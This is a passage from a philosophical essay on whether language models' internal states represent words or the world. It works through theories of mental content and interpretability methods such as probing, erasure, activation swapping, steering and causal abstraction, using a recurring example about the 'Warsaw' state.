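Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, argues that structural and analog representation are the same kind. Thermometers, photographs and maps all use magnitudes to represent magnitudes, and they differ only in how many dimensions they have. A thermometer tracks temperature over time, while a photograph records brightness across two dimensions of space. For Maley, whether a system computes with a representation is a separate question from what kind of representation it is.

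The two accounts disagree less than it seems, since both allow that states can mirror a domain even if no operation uses the match. They differ over whether to call such states structural. Mallory's terms are more convenient for language models, where the open question is usually whether the model uses the match.

Mallory has also conceded that homomorphism is a better standard than the partial isomorphism he first used. Maley argues for it with the example of a thermometer that moves in whole degrees, which has only 101 heights to represent the infinitely many temperatures between 0 and 100 °C. Mallory's reason is instead that two vehicles may stand for the same thing. Strictly, these reasons call for functions in opposite directions, since Maley maps things to vehicles and Mallory maps vehicles to things. A language model may well need both allowances, because it can blur distinctions between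 things and store one fact in several places.

### Colours and places

The best-known comparison of a language model with the perceptible world shows only that their structures match to some degree. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, put 18 common colour words into sentences such as "the skirt is red". They compared the similarities among a model's internal states for these words with the similarities that people see among the colours. In the best layer of BERT, the rank correlation was 0.24, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This was statistically significant, but fastText, a simpler method that gives each word one fixed vector, reached 0.23, and a count of which words occur near each other reached 0.17.

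Abdou and colleagues did not change any of the model's internal states, so their study does not show whether later layers respond to these similarities or whether the similarities help the model answer questions about colour. The result for simple word counts also suggests that the match with colours could be a side effect of a match with patterns in text.

To test success relevance, researchers must make a match better or worse and measure the effect on the task. Williams discusses such an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2023), who altered two models' internal states for city names. Moving a state away from the position that fitted the city's real coordinates made the models clearly worse at naming its country, while moving it closer helped only slightly. This is better evidence than the colour study provides, but Williams points out that Chen and colleagues did not test rival matches,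 such as a match with which place names tend to occur together in text.

### The verdict on the Warsaw state

On a structural theory, the Warsaw state can represent Warsaw only as one of a family of states for countries and cities. The family mirrors the relation between countries and capitals fairly well, and the interventions give some evidence that later processing is sensitive to this structure. No experiment described here tests whether the match with actual capitals explains the model's success. So on this theory the state may represent the city, which is roughly what Williams concludes about language models in general.

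The relation between countries and capitals also cannot single out Warsaw. Suppose we read the states for "Poland" and "Warsaw" as representing China and Beijing, and the states for "China" and "Beijing" as representing Poland and Warsaw. Every country would still be one step from its capital, so the match would be just as good. Other relations would rule out this reading, such as Warsaw being closer to Berlin than Beijing is. But they count only if the model exploits them too, and the Warsaw state occurs so late in the network that few layers remain in which it could.

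A defender can instead appeal to the model's success. The model answers questions about Poland well because this state leads it to print "Warsaw", and interpreting the state as representing Beijing would not explain that success. This is reasonable, but it relies on what the printed word means and what counts as a correct response, neither of which is part of the model's internal structure. Williams can accept this because he claims only that structure contributes to content.

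## Representation as a convenient description

Teleosemantic and structural theories treat a state's content as a fact for researchers to discover. The philosopher Frances Egan, in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, denies that any special relation between a state and the world gives the state its content. On her "deflationary" account, the computation in a brain or a machine is real, but describing its states as about flies or cities is a gloss, an informal description people choose because it suits their purposes.

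### Egan's account

We can map the physical states of an adding device to numbers so that whenever its inputs are in the states mapped to 2 and 3, its output goes into the state mapped to 5. This mapping compactly describes what causes what inside the device, and it allows us to say that the states represent numbers. Egan calls these numbers "mathematical contents" and sees little point in asking whether the states really represent them.

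She treats vision in the same way. An early stage of the visual system takes in the light intensity at each point of an image and computes how quickly the intensity changes across it. This computation can be described without mentioning objects. The theory's "ecological component" adds facts about the animal's normal surroundings, such as that light often changes sharply at the edges of things. In Egan's view, the computation and these facts together fully explain how the animal finds edges, without any claim about what its states represent. Researchers may still say that a state "represents an edge", because this connects the mechanism to the ability they set out to explain and lets them classify its operations as accurate or mistaken.

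A language model suits this account well because its computation is mathematical by design. The Warsaw state is a vector, and the weights determine exactly what later layers do with it. The ecological component would be that people usually write "Warsaw" when the question is about Poland's capital, because Warsaw is the capital. Egan wants a theory to describe the causal organization compactly, so a list of every multiplication in the network would not be enough. Researchers have found compact descriptions for only some of what models do.

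Egan's main argument for treating content as a gloss is that the facts allow several contents. For the frog's state, she thinks a theorist may choose "fly" to explain the frog's place in its environment, "food" to explain how it survives, or "small dark moving thing" to explain how the mechanism works. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation*, replies that being unable to say exactly what a state represents doesn't show that it represents nothing. How the mechanism works and where the animal lives also rule out many candidates. This is a good reply, but it leaves the realist with a rather vague content. For the Warsaw state, the remaining candidates include the city and the word, and the original question was which of these the state represents.

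Another objection concerns how researchers find the states that Egan considers real. In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies point out that neuroscientists look for activity that correlates with something it might represent, and then revise the vehicle, its content and its function together. The vehicle may start as single cells and end up as a whole population. Mace and Roskies argue that if content labels are so central to identifying vehicles, Egan cannot keep them out of the theory. Language model researchers work in much the same way. Merullo and colleagues, for example, found the Warsaw state by looking for the layer at which "Warsaw" became the top word.

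Egan partly answered a reader who raised a similar worry. Theorists start from abilities that they describe in terms of content, but their eventual explanation need not mention content. Similarly, a doctor may find a tumour by following a patient's description of the pain, though the description is not part of the tumour. The answer works if researchers can later confirm by causal tests that they have identified a real unit. Egan's realism about vehicles would be harder to maintain if different labels led researchers to divide the same activity in different ways and each division passed the tests.

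### Causal mediators

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience*, set out what neuroscientists try to establish before they say that a brain response represents a feature of the world. Their example is a response to the ripeness of an apple:

- It is sensitive if someone could tell from the response how ripe the apple is.
- It is specific if the response changes mostly when ripeness changes.
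- It is invariant if other features, such as colour, make little difference.
- It is functional if it makes the information available to later processes, for instance by causing the person to eat the apple.

They define sensitivity and specificity mathematically, for a feature *s* and a response *r*:

- sensitivity = *I*(*s*; *r*) / *H*(*s*)
- specificity = *I*(*s*; *r*) / *H*(*r*)

*H* measures how much a variable varies, and *I* measures how much information the two variables share. Suppose a model's prompts mention Poland, France, Japan and China equally often, so that *H*(*s*) is 2 bits. A state with one pattern for the European countries and another for the Asian ones shares 1 bit with the country, so its sensitivity is 1/2 and its specificity is 1. Suppose instead that the prompts also come equally often in two languages, and a state has a different pattern for each country in each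 language. Its eight patterns carry 3 bits, 2 of which it shares with the country, so its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 2/3.

A doorbell shows why someone might want more than this. The current in its wire flows when a visitor presses the button and rarely otherwise, is the same whoever the visitor is, and rings the bell. It therefore does well on all four counts, but we can explain the ringing without saying that the current represents anything.

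John Krakauer and William Ramsey make a related argument against Pohl and colleagues, which Sprevak and Fallon describe in *Intro to the Symposium*, the introduction to a 2026 collection of papers. On their account, Krakauer and Ramsey argue that a "causal mediator", a link in the chain from stimulus to behaviour, explains and predicts as much as a neural representation does. Krakauer and Ramsey conclude that the standard of evidence must rise, and that it should depend, for example, on how higher-level computations "consume" the state.

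This standard needs care, because every use of a state is also a causal process. If having a causal description were enough to rule out representation, no physical system would represent anything. Ramsey has defended realism about representation elsewhere, so he presumably wants a test that some states can pass. A traveller's use of a map suggests what such a test might look for. The traveller combines the lines on the map with a destination and could use the same lines for another trip, so the lines do not trigger one particular movement. Calling the map a link between a stimulus and a response would leave out most of how it works.

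The revised version of *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) presents the four properties as dimensions for characterizing representations. This gives researchers a common vocabulary, but a response could score highly on every dimension and still be only a mediator.

### One word in four disciplines

Some of these disagreements arise because people use "representation" differently. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, compare its uses in philosophy, neuroscience, cognitive science and computer science. Their paper is an adversarial collaboration, written jointly by researchers with different views, and they don't try to agree on a definition. They distinguish three levels:

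| Level | What makes a state a representation | Where this use is common | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It carries information about something | Machine learning | A correlation |
| 2 | The information could serve the system's goals and is in a format the system could use | Neuroscience and parts of machine learning | A simple decoder can read it |
| 3 | The system actually uses the state | Philosophy and some neuroscience | Changing the state changes behaviour |

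Cognitive scientists usually expect more than Level 1 because they want to explain how a system performs its tasks. At Level 1, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. The signal leaving the retina carries information about which object a person is looking at, but a simple decoder can't extract it, so on the usual Level 2 analysis the signal doesn't represent the object. The classic Level 3 evidence comes from monkeys judging which way a field of dots is moving. When researchers intervened on a brain area that responds to motion, the monkeys' judgements changed.

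The levels also differ in how they account for error. People who put on prism glasses reach to the wrong side of an object, even though their visual system carries as much information as before. Level 1 gives no reason to call this a misrepresentation. At Level 3, researchers can look for the state that caused the mistaken reach, or for a later process that misused a good state.

The Warsaw state meets all three levels' requirements: it varies with the country in the prompt, a simple decoder can read it, and swapping it changes the answer. Baker and colleagues warn that meeting them is not enough to determine a content, citing the frog as an example.

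Nina Poth and Annika Schuster go further and argue, in Sprevak and Fallon's summary, that AI's concept of representation is fundamentally different from the concepts in cognitive science and scientific modelling. They differ over semantic content, the ability to misrepresent, and use. Level 1 shows the contrast, since it counts any non-constant function of the input as a representation of it, even if the function can't be mistaken and nothing uses it. If engineers mean only this, finding "representations" in a model is no evidence that the model represents cities the way a person does.

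The argument is convincing for engineers who compare ways of encoding data, but less so for researchers who change a model's internal states to find out which ones it uses and why it makes mistakes. Baker and colleagues place such experiments at Level 3, along with the monkey studies.

Landau and Keren discuss a case in which a conclusion moved from the engineering sense of "representation" to the philosophical one. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Huh and colleagues (2024), reported that models agree more about which inputs are similar as they improve, and proposed that they are converging on the structure of a single reality. Landau and Keren object that such agreement doesn't establish what any of the states represent, and might only show that models develop similar useful structures. Gröger and colleagues (2026) proved that chance matches become more common as models grow.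 When they corrected for this, many of the reported effects disappeared, though models still agreed on some local structure.

In *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa nevertheless defend the word's ambiguity in neuroscience. Scientists want neural representations to explain abilities such as memory, but they do not yet know whether the explanation will involve single cells, networks or something else, so a strict definition might exclude the right answer. The word can be useful even while it is ambiguous. For example, cells in the retina respond to pressure as well as light, which is why people see spots when they press on their eyes. Scientists say that these cells represent light rather than pressure because only their response to light contributes to vision.

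This is a good reason not to settle on one definition while the search continues. It does not justify changing definitions halfway through an argument, and Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa accept that some ambiguity is harmful. Someone who reports that a model "represents" Warsaw can easily add whether the evidence is that the model contains information about Warsaw or that it uses that information.

### Interpreting the whole system

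Interpretationists, such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has the beliefs and desires that the best overall interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it. A good interpretation portrays the system as largely rational and largely right about its surroundings, and it predicts what the system will do. On this view, the system really has those beliefs even if no part of it corresponds to any one of them.

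In Dennett's example, the designer of one chess program complained that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. This was a useful description of how the rival program played, but no line of its code contained such an instruction, and the tendency came from the program as a whole.

A chatbot might name Warsaw as Poland's capital, plan a visit to the parliament there and correct a user who writes "Kraków". The best interpretation of this behaviour may well be that the chatbot has the information that Warsaw is the capital. Hochman and colleagues found that the fact has no single location in the network, but that would not matter to this interpretation. An internal state could have content only by contributing to the behaviour being interpreted, and many states might have no content.

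Interpretationism differs from Egan's view because an interpretation can be wrong even if it suits a theorist's purposes. The two views are more similar when rival interpretations fit the behaviour equally well, since an interpretationist will then usually say that there is no fact about which is right. This could happen often with chatbots, which may defend the answer "Warsaw" in one conversation and give in to an insistent user in the next. Whether chatbots are consistent enough to have beliefs is a separate question.

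Nicholas Shea, a realist, has also moved some way towards interpreting whole systems. Sprevak and Fallon report that he argues an agent's representations must be coherent to some degree, and that the agent needs a mechanism to keep them coherent. Realists might therefore do better to attribute an agent's representations all together rather than one at a time.

### Why content labels predict behaviour

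Content labels predict the results of experiments, which may seem surprising if content is only a gloss. In Agarwal's swapping experiment, for example, the model answered "Tokyo", as anyone who had labelled the copied state "Tokyo" would expect. Orlandi raises this challenge in general form. A realist can say that Egan's mapping captures the causes of behaviour because the system really computes with states that have content.

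Some philosophers go further and treat such experiments as the best evidence for realism. They argue that scientists can manipulate representations and so have good reason to believe in them (summarized in *Editors’ introduction*, Artiga and Martínez 2025). *Representations are (still) theoretical posits* (Drayson 2025) rejects this argument because deciding whether an experimenter has manipulated a representation, or only some activity, requires a theory of what representations are.

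A deflationist can explain Agarwal's result without content. For any two prompts *i* and *j* about capitals, the swap gives:

- answer(prompt *i* with the state from prompt *j*) = answer(prompt *j*).

This rule doesn't mention cities, so a researcher who called the state "number 17" could use it equally well. It also covers mistakes. If a model wrongly gives Sydney as Australia's capital, a researcher using the rule would expect copying the state to produce "Sydney", while one relying on the label "the capital of Australia" would expect "Canberra".

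Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, develop this kind of description into a general account of computation. Roughly, a network implements a simple causal model if changing its internal states has the same effects as changing the corresponding variables in that model. They think the role of representation is best studied in connection with prediction and generalization. Content labels are most useful for generalization. A researcher who labels an earlier state "Tokyo" can predict, before anyone has tried it, that inserting the state will change answers about rivers or local food, while a researcher who only calls it "state number 17" has no basis for that prediction.

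The deflationist answers that the model learned from people who knew about Tokyo, so the effects of the state tend to match the facts about the city. The label lets researchers use their own knowledge of Tokyo to guess those effects. This is a good answer, but it concedes much of what realists want, because it accepts that the state has a reliable connection to the city and that this connection helps explain the model's success. *From Explanatory Success to Cautious Realism* maintains that philosophers largely agree that content is a matter of causal relations and functions of this sort. The remaining dispute is whether those facts determine a single content regardless of what anyone wants to explain.

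No single intervention can settle that dispute, because both sides expect the same result. An intervention can only show that one label predicts the model's behavior better than another. For example, if researchers inserted the late "Tokyo" state into a question about which river runs through the capital, the model would probably answer "Tokyo". The label "about to print 'Tokyo'" would then predict the answer better than the label "the city of Tokyo". A realist would take this as evidence about the state's content, and a deflationist would take it as evidence about the state's causal role.

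Results across many states and purposes could favour one side. Realists should expect the same label to work best whether researchers want to predict answers, repair errors or describe the mechanism, while deflationists should expect the best label to vary with the purpose. It does vary for the frog and for the model trained on pupils' geography tests, where one label for the model's state works best for explaining its answers and another for describing the app's failures. Egan could accept both labels and hold that there is no further question about which is correct.

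On this evidence, the deflationary description fits the Warsaw state better. The state depends on the country in the prompt and leads to the word in the answer, and calling it a representation of the city adds no successful prediction. The label "Warsaw" is still not arbitrary, because labeling the state "Beijing" would lead us to predict the wrong answer. Earlier states are better candidates for what Krakauer and Ramsey require, because a state used to answer many different questions about the city would be more than a link to one printed word.

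## Does the model use the information found in its states?

Most realists about content, unlike Egan, hold that a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and later processing relies on that information. Researchers can test both conditions. Finding information in a model's states has turned out to be easy, so most of the difficulty is in showing that the model uses it.

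### Harding's criteria

Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalizing Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) turned the philosophers' conditions into tests for language models. Geiger and colleagues, of whom Harding is one, summarize her account. A state *R* represents a property *P*, in the context of a given task, if it meets three criteria:

- Information: *R* bears information about *P*.
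- Use: the system uses this information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible for *R* to misrepresent *P*.

Roughly, a probe tests the first criterion and an intervention tests the second.

Under these criteria, a model represents something only relative to a task. It might represent a noun's number for choosing a verb but not for translating the sentence. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes attributions of representation less general and so less explanatory. This is a real drawback, because one reason to say that a state represents Warsaw is to explain answers to many different questions. But any single intervention measures an effect on a single task, so Harding's conclusions don't go beyond the experimental evidence. Researchers who want a more general conclusion can test more tasks.

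### Reading a state with a probe

The simplest probe is linear. To detect whether the subject of a sentence is plural, it computes

- *p*(plural | *h*) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>).

Here *h* is the language model's activation vector. Training the probe on labelled examples sets the weights *w* and the number *b* without changing the language model. The function σ turns any number into a probability.

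A probe with thousands of weights can fit its training examples by memorizing them, so researchers report its accuracy on examples held out of training. But if "keys" appears in both the training and held-out sentences, the probe may only have learned that "keys" goes with the label "plural". To detect this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019) proposed control tasks, in which researchers give each word a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. These labels follow no pattern, so the probe can succeed only by memorizing them. A probe that scores 96% on the real task has found something in the states if it scores 60% on the control task, but may have found very little if it scores 94%.

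Probing became popular between 2016 and 2019. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that it revealed many kinds of information in models' activations. However, *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a probe detects only a correlation between a state and what came before it, not what the state does afterwards.

The information criterion is also very easy to meet. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, ignoring rounding, a transformer language model almost certainly keeps different inputs distinct at every layer, even with random weights. A powerful enough probe could therefore recover any fact about the input text from a model that has learned nothing. This is a good reason to prefer simple probes, which can find only information in an accessible form.

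### Erasing, swapping and steering

To test for use, researchers rely on three main kinds of intervention.

Erasing removes the part of the state that carries the information. If the model then does worse at the task, it relied on something in that part. If it does no worse, the model may not have been using the information, or it may have another copy, as Hochman and colleagues found for facts.

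Swapping replaces all or part of a state with its counterpart from another input. This is a more demanding test because the model must give a particular new answer, such as "Tokyo" in Agarwal's experiment, which damage alone would rarely produce.

Steering adds a chosen direction to the model's state. This shows that the output responds to that direction, but not that the model relies on it without the intervention. A large enough addition may change the output through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

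All three need a comparison with a random direction of the same size. If removing or adding the random direction has as much effect, the result doesn't show whether the model uses the information in question.

### A worked example: subject-verb agreement

Lasri and colleagues (2022) used these methods to erase information about grammatical number from a model's activations and found that the model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects. Millière and Buckner consider this strong evidence that the model had used the information. The example below follows the same logic, but all its numbers are invented.

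The model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" or "is". The subject is plural, but the nearest noun is singular, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose "is". A researcher collects the states at the last token of many such sentences and trains a probe to detect whether the subject is plural. Suppose states have only two entries, this sentence produces *h* = (2, 1), and the probe has *w* = (0.6, 0.8) and *b* = 0. Then *w* · *h* = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88, so the probe correctly classifies the subject as plural. Its held-out accuracy is 96%, against 60% on the control task.

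The researcher then erases this information by subtracting everything in the state that lies along *w*:

- *h* − (*w* · *h*)*w* = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6).

For the new state, *w* · *h* = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the probe gives 0.5, no better than a guess. In a real model, other directions may still carry the information, so researchers can keep training new probes and removing their directions until no linear probe does better than chance. Subtracting twice as much from the original state reverses the information. The state becomes (−0.4, −2.2), which the probe classifies as singular, with a probability of 0.12 for "plural".

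The model now chooses its verbs from the altered states:

| Change to the state | Correct verb form (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| Random direction removed | 94% |
| Number erased | 56% |
| Number reversed | 12% |

Guessing between two verb forms would give 50% accuracy. Erasing grammatical number from the model's states brings accuracy close to that, while removing an arbitrary direction does not (second row). The last row is the best evidence that the model uses the information, because the model consistently chooses the verb form that matches the altered state, whereas a model that was only damaged would guess.

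If the model had still scored 94% after the erasure, the probe would have found information that the model did not need at that point. For example, the model might have used attention to get the number directly from the word "keys".

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a model's refusal of harmful requests to explain what one can conclude from such results. A successful probe shows that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not that the model represents refusal there. If an intervention succeeds, it shows that changing the layer changes refusal under the conditions tested. It doesn't show that researchers have found the only mechanism, or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of prompt.

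### Readable but hard to steer

In real models, a direction that is good for reading information is often much less good for changing behaviour. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied relations such as that between a city and its country, or an animal and its class. They first tested whether they could read the right country from a model's state for "Paris" in "Paris is part of". They then tried to move Paris to Germany by changing the state at every layer:

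- *h* ← *h* + β‖*h*‖(*v*<sub>Germany</sub> − *v*<sub>France</sub>).

Each *v* is the direction they had found for a country, ‖*h*‖ is the length of the state, and β sets the strength of the push. The intervention succeeded if the model then assigned a higher probability to "Germany" than to "France".

Across four models and five subject areas, reading accuracy ranged from about 0.5 to over 0.9, while the success rate of interventions was mostly between 0.35 and 0.7, and below 0.2 for research topics in every model. The directions mattered, because random pushes of the same size almost never worked (0.0014, compared with 0.56, in Llama 3.1 8B). But in Qwen3 14B, the largest of the four models, Sakata and colleagues could read an organism's class correctly 80% of the time and change it only 12% of the time.

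Despite its low score on organisms, Qwen3 14B must have used some information about these relations, because Sakata and colleagues kept only questions that the models answered correctly. The score is more likely low because the model relies mainly on other directions, or because this kind of steering works poorly on it. A result from Llama 3.1 8B supports the first explanation. When the researchers applied the mapping fitted to one subject area to another, they could often still read the relation, but steering mostly failed.

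Some of the successful interventions had wider effects. In one case, changing only the country of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco also changed Llama 3.1 8B's answers about its region and continent, to Northern Africa and Africa. This effect goes beyond a link to one printed word, so it is closer to what Krakauer and Ramsey require of a representation. But on average, the required changes occurred only 30 to 45% of the time, depending on the model.

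### The right answer inside a wrong one

A state can also contain the correct answer when the model gives a wrong one. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave small models prompts that assigned "apple" to KEY1 and, after a long stretch of filler, "banana" to KEY2. After more filler, the prompt asked for KEY1. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B was right in only 20% of trials. But when it named a wrong word from the list of about 50 possible answers, a linear probe on its last layer recovered the right word 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance.

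That figure leaves out the 36% of errors in which the model named none of the listed words, and it is the best of four results. With longer filler or a harder version of the task, the probe recovered the right word in 12 to 39% of such errors. All four results are well above chance, so the information had often reached the last layer without determining the answer.

By Harding's second criterion, the state did not represent the answer on those trials, at least for the task of giving the answer. That may seem too strict, because if the same kind of state leads to the right answer on easier trials, one could equally say that the state represented the answer and a later step went wrong, as Baker and colleagues allow for people wearing prism glasses. But saying this requires evidence that the model uses such states when it succeeds, which a probe trained only on errors cannot provide.

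### Readable early in training

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested six Pythia models at eight points in training, from step 1,000 to step 143,000. At step 1,000, a linear probe could already read the relevant variable almost perfectly in every model, scoring at least 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. The largest model's answers scored only 0.52 at that step and reached 0.91 by the end of training, so the information was readable long before the model's answers reflected it.

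Xun's data do not show representations becoming causal, despite the subtitle's claim that they "Become Readable Before They Become Causal". Adding the probe's direction to the state had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step. It made answers worse in four, all within the first 2,000 steps, and better in one, where the effect had disappeared by the next measurement. About two of the 48 would cross Xun's threshold by chance. However, these results are only weak evidence that the models did not use the information, because each edit was small and affected only one place in the network. In the two largest models, the measurement noise was also greater than the largest effect Xun observed anywhere.

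### Misleading interventions

Interventions can also make a model appear to use information that it doesn't use. Later layers learned to process the states that text produces, and an artificial state such as (0.8, −0.6) may be unlike any of them. If performance then falls, the model may be malfunctioning because the state is unfamiliar. Similarly, when Wurgaft and colleagues moved a state straight across the loop of weekdays, unrelated words became more likely. The usual remedy is the interchange intervention, which sets a state only to values that it takes for some real input.

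This remedy is incomplete when researchers swap only part of a state, because the new part and the old remainder may never occur together. Makelov and colleagues (2024) described an illusion that can result. Suppose that the first entry of a state is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but has no effect on later layers. The second entry is 0 for every real sentence, but setting it to 1 would make the model print a plural verb. The model therefore does not use the information about number in this state.

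A researcher now swaps only the part of the state that lies along the diagonal direction *u* = (1, 1)/√2, from a plural sentence into a singular one:

- (−1, 0) + [*u* · (1, 0) − *u* · (−1, 0)]*u* = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The second entry is now 1, so the model prints a plural verb. The swap caused this by combining a signal the model doesn't use with a switch that real sentences never change, which makes it wrongly seem that the researcher has found the direction in which the model stores number. Swapping the whole state would have exposed the mistake, because the result would be (1, 0) and the verb would not change.

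### Causal abstraction

Showing that a model uses one piece of information still falls short of showing how it solves a task. Causal abstraction, the framework that Geiger and colleagues defend, sets a standard for the larger claim that a network implements an algorithm. The algorithm might have two steps: find the subject's number, then choose the matching verb. Researchers need a mapping τ that translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and a second mapping ω that pairs interventions on the network with interventions on the algorithm. The network *L* implements the algorithm *H* if, for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

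- τ(Run(*L*<sub>*i*</sub>)) = Run(*H*<sub>ω(*i*)</sub>).

In other words, changing the network, running it and translating the result gives the same outcome as making the corresponding change to the algorithm and running that. To test this, researchers swap the part of the state they have mapped to "number" from one sentence into another and count how often the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

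The variables rarely correspond to single neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Its individual neurons did not correspond to the steps of the obvious algorithm, but the steps could be found after rotating the activation space. This raises the question of which other transformations of the space researchers should allow.

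Sutter and colleagues proved that, without limits on the mapping and given a few mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task counts under this standard as an abstraction of any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different states, that every layer has some state leading to each possible output, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps. Roughly, if each state belongs to only one input, a mapping can relabel the states with whatever values the algorithm's variables should have for those inputs. It can also make each swap end in a state that produces the required output. Newman's objection to structural matches therefore still applies when the match is tested with interventions.

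The experiments went beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". With a flexible nonlinear mapping, untrained language models matched the proposed algorithm on 100% of swaps. Those models had random weights and could not do the task, so the match must have come from the mapping.

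### Which mappings to allow

The most common restriction is to linear mappings, such as rotations. Later layers can probably pick up information easily if a linear mapping can find it, so a linear match is more likely to reflect something the network does. Sutter and colleagues' results fit this reasoning. In the largest model they tested, the linear mapping's score rose as the model learned the task, while the most flexible mapping scored almost perfectly from the start.

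But models may not store everything linearly. Geiger and colleagues know of no variable that a pretrained large language model stores nonlinearly, though small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences do store variables this way. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear mappings but say they cannot formally justify the preference. They also found that a linear mapping sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, which suggests that even a linear mapping can learn part of the task.

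A second restriction is that the mapping must work on new cases. Sutter and colleagues found that a mapping they tested failed on names that were not in its training data. Geiger and colleagues give a philosophical reason for this restriction. They accept that a network implements every algorithm that some mapping fits, because each mapping allows someone, in principle, to control the network. But they deny that every such claim explains much. Researchers want to predict what a model will do with inputs nobody has tried, and they can do this only with an algorithm that the network also applies to new inputs. For example, a model that really checks whether a price lies between two numbers should still succeed when the currency changes from dollars to lira.

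Requiring a mapping to work on new cases seems better than requiring it to be linear, because a mapping that has in effect memorized the answers will fail on new cases whether it is linear or not. This requirement also allows more than one good description of a network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should stop looking for the single true way to divide a network into parts, since different divisions serve different purposes. This is a much weaker claim than saying that all divisions are equally good.

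Geiger and colleagues also mention a third option, to admit only mappings that respect what the states represent according to an independent theory of content. A teleosemanticist has such a theory, but a conceptual role theorist does not, because on that view a state gets its content from its causal role. If an unrestricted mapping can give a state almost any role, conceptual role theory needs one of the other restrictions before it assigns any content.

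### What each position can accept

On a purely informational theory, a good probe is evidence of representation whether or not the model uses the information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) observes that if mental representation consists of carrying information, nothing special prevents language models from representing the world. But untrained networks also carry a great deal of information, so the theory needs at least some limit on how the information is encoded.

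Teleosemanticists need evidence that the model uses a state and that training kept the state because of that use. In Xun's results, a variable is readable at step 1,000, when the model's answers are still close to chance. The variable's presence at that point cannot be due to its success in producing right answers, although such success might explain why it persists. Structural theorists need interventions on relations between states, which most of these experiments do not include.

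Deflationists can accept every result in this section as a fact about causes. Interpretationists can too, but when a model's behaviour supports attributing a belief to it, they do not count an unused internal state as evidence against that attribution. These results do not affect Gubelmann's account of word meaning.

The evidence that the model uses the Warsaw state avoids the problems with interventions described above. Agarwal swapped whole states from real prompts, so the diagonal illusion does not arise. The experiment also used no trained mapping between the state and the answer.

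## Do internal states represent words or the world?

A state can carry information that a model uses and still be about words. The experiments on the Warsaw state are equally consistent with its being about Poland's capital or about which word usually follows "The capital of Poland is". *Representation in large language models* argues that language models use representations, but leaves open whether these are about text or the wider world.

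It is hard to tell whether a model's internal states represent words or the world, because patterns in text often match facts about the world. People write "Warsaw" near "Poland" mostly because of facts about Poland, so states that match this pattern in the text also match the facts. Williams points out that the match with the facts could then be a side effect that explains nothing about how the model works. The most useful evidence comes from cases where text and the world differ. For example, people write about imaginary things and things that no longer exist, and they probably mention Australia alongside Sydney more often than alongside Canberra, its capital.

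### If Poland moved its capital

Williams imagines that Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. The news spreads slowly, so most people keep writing that the capital is Warsaw, and nobody retrains the model. When a user asks for the capital of Poland, the model answers "Warsaw". The model has failed if its task is to give true answers, but it has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write, because "Warsaw" is still the most likely next word.

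The output is the same under both descriptions, so Williams uses the model's training to decide between them. Pretraining rewards matching the text, so a false statement is the right prediction if the text contains it. Post-training rewards true answers, at least where raters recognize them. By this standard, GPT2-Medium, which had only pretraining, would still succeed after the move, while a chatbot trained on human ratings would fail. But raters who had not heard about the move would still reward "Warsaw", like the judges who thought that Sydney was Australia's capital.

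Even if we settled what task a model performs, that would not determine what its internal states represent. Suppose a prompt calls for text about Poland's capital by someone who is bad at geography. Williams suggests that a model might start from the real capital and then adjust its answer towards a likely mistake. It would be predicting text, but it would use a fact about Poland to do so. Another model might go straight from "Poland" to the words that usually accompany it.

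To test whether a model relies on its states matching the world or matching text, Williams proposes altering the arrangement of those states in two ways. One change would bring it closer to the real pairs of countries and capitals, and the other closer to the pairs most common in text, such as Nigeria and Lagos. Whichever change helps the model more would show which match it relies on. "Helps" has to mean predicting text better for a purely pretrained model, though it can mean giving more true answers for a chatbot. Williams therefore faults Chen and colleagues' experiment on city locations for scoring two purely pretrained models on whether they named the right country. The scoring choice probably made little difference, since people seldom write that a city is in the wrong country.

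### Coordinates and dates

The best-known evidence that language models represent the world came from Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark in 2024. They gave Llama-2 models the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures and trained linear probes to read latitude, longitude and year of death from the models' states. They scored the probes on names held out of training by

- *R*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)².

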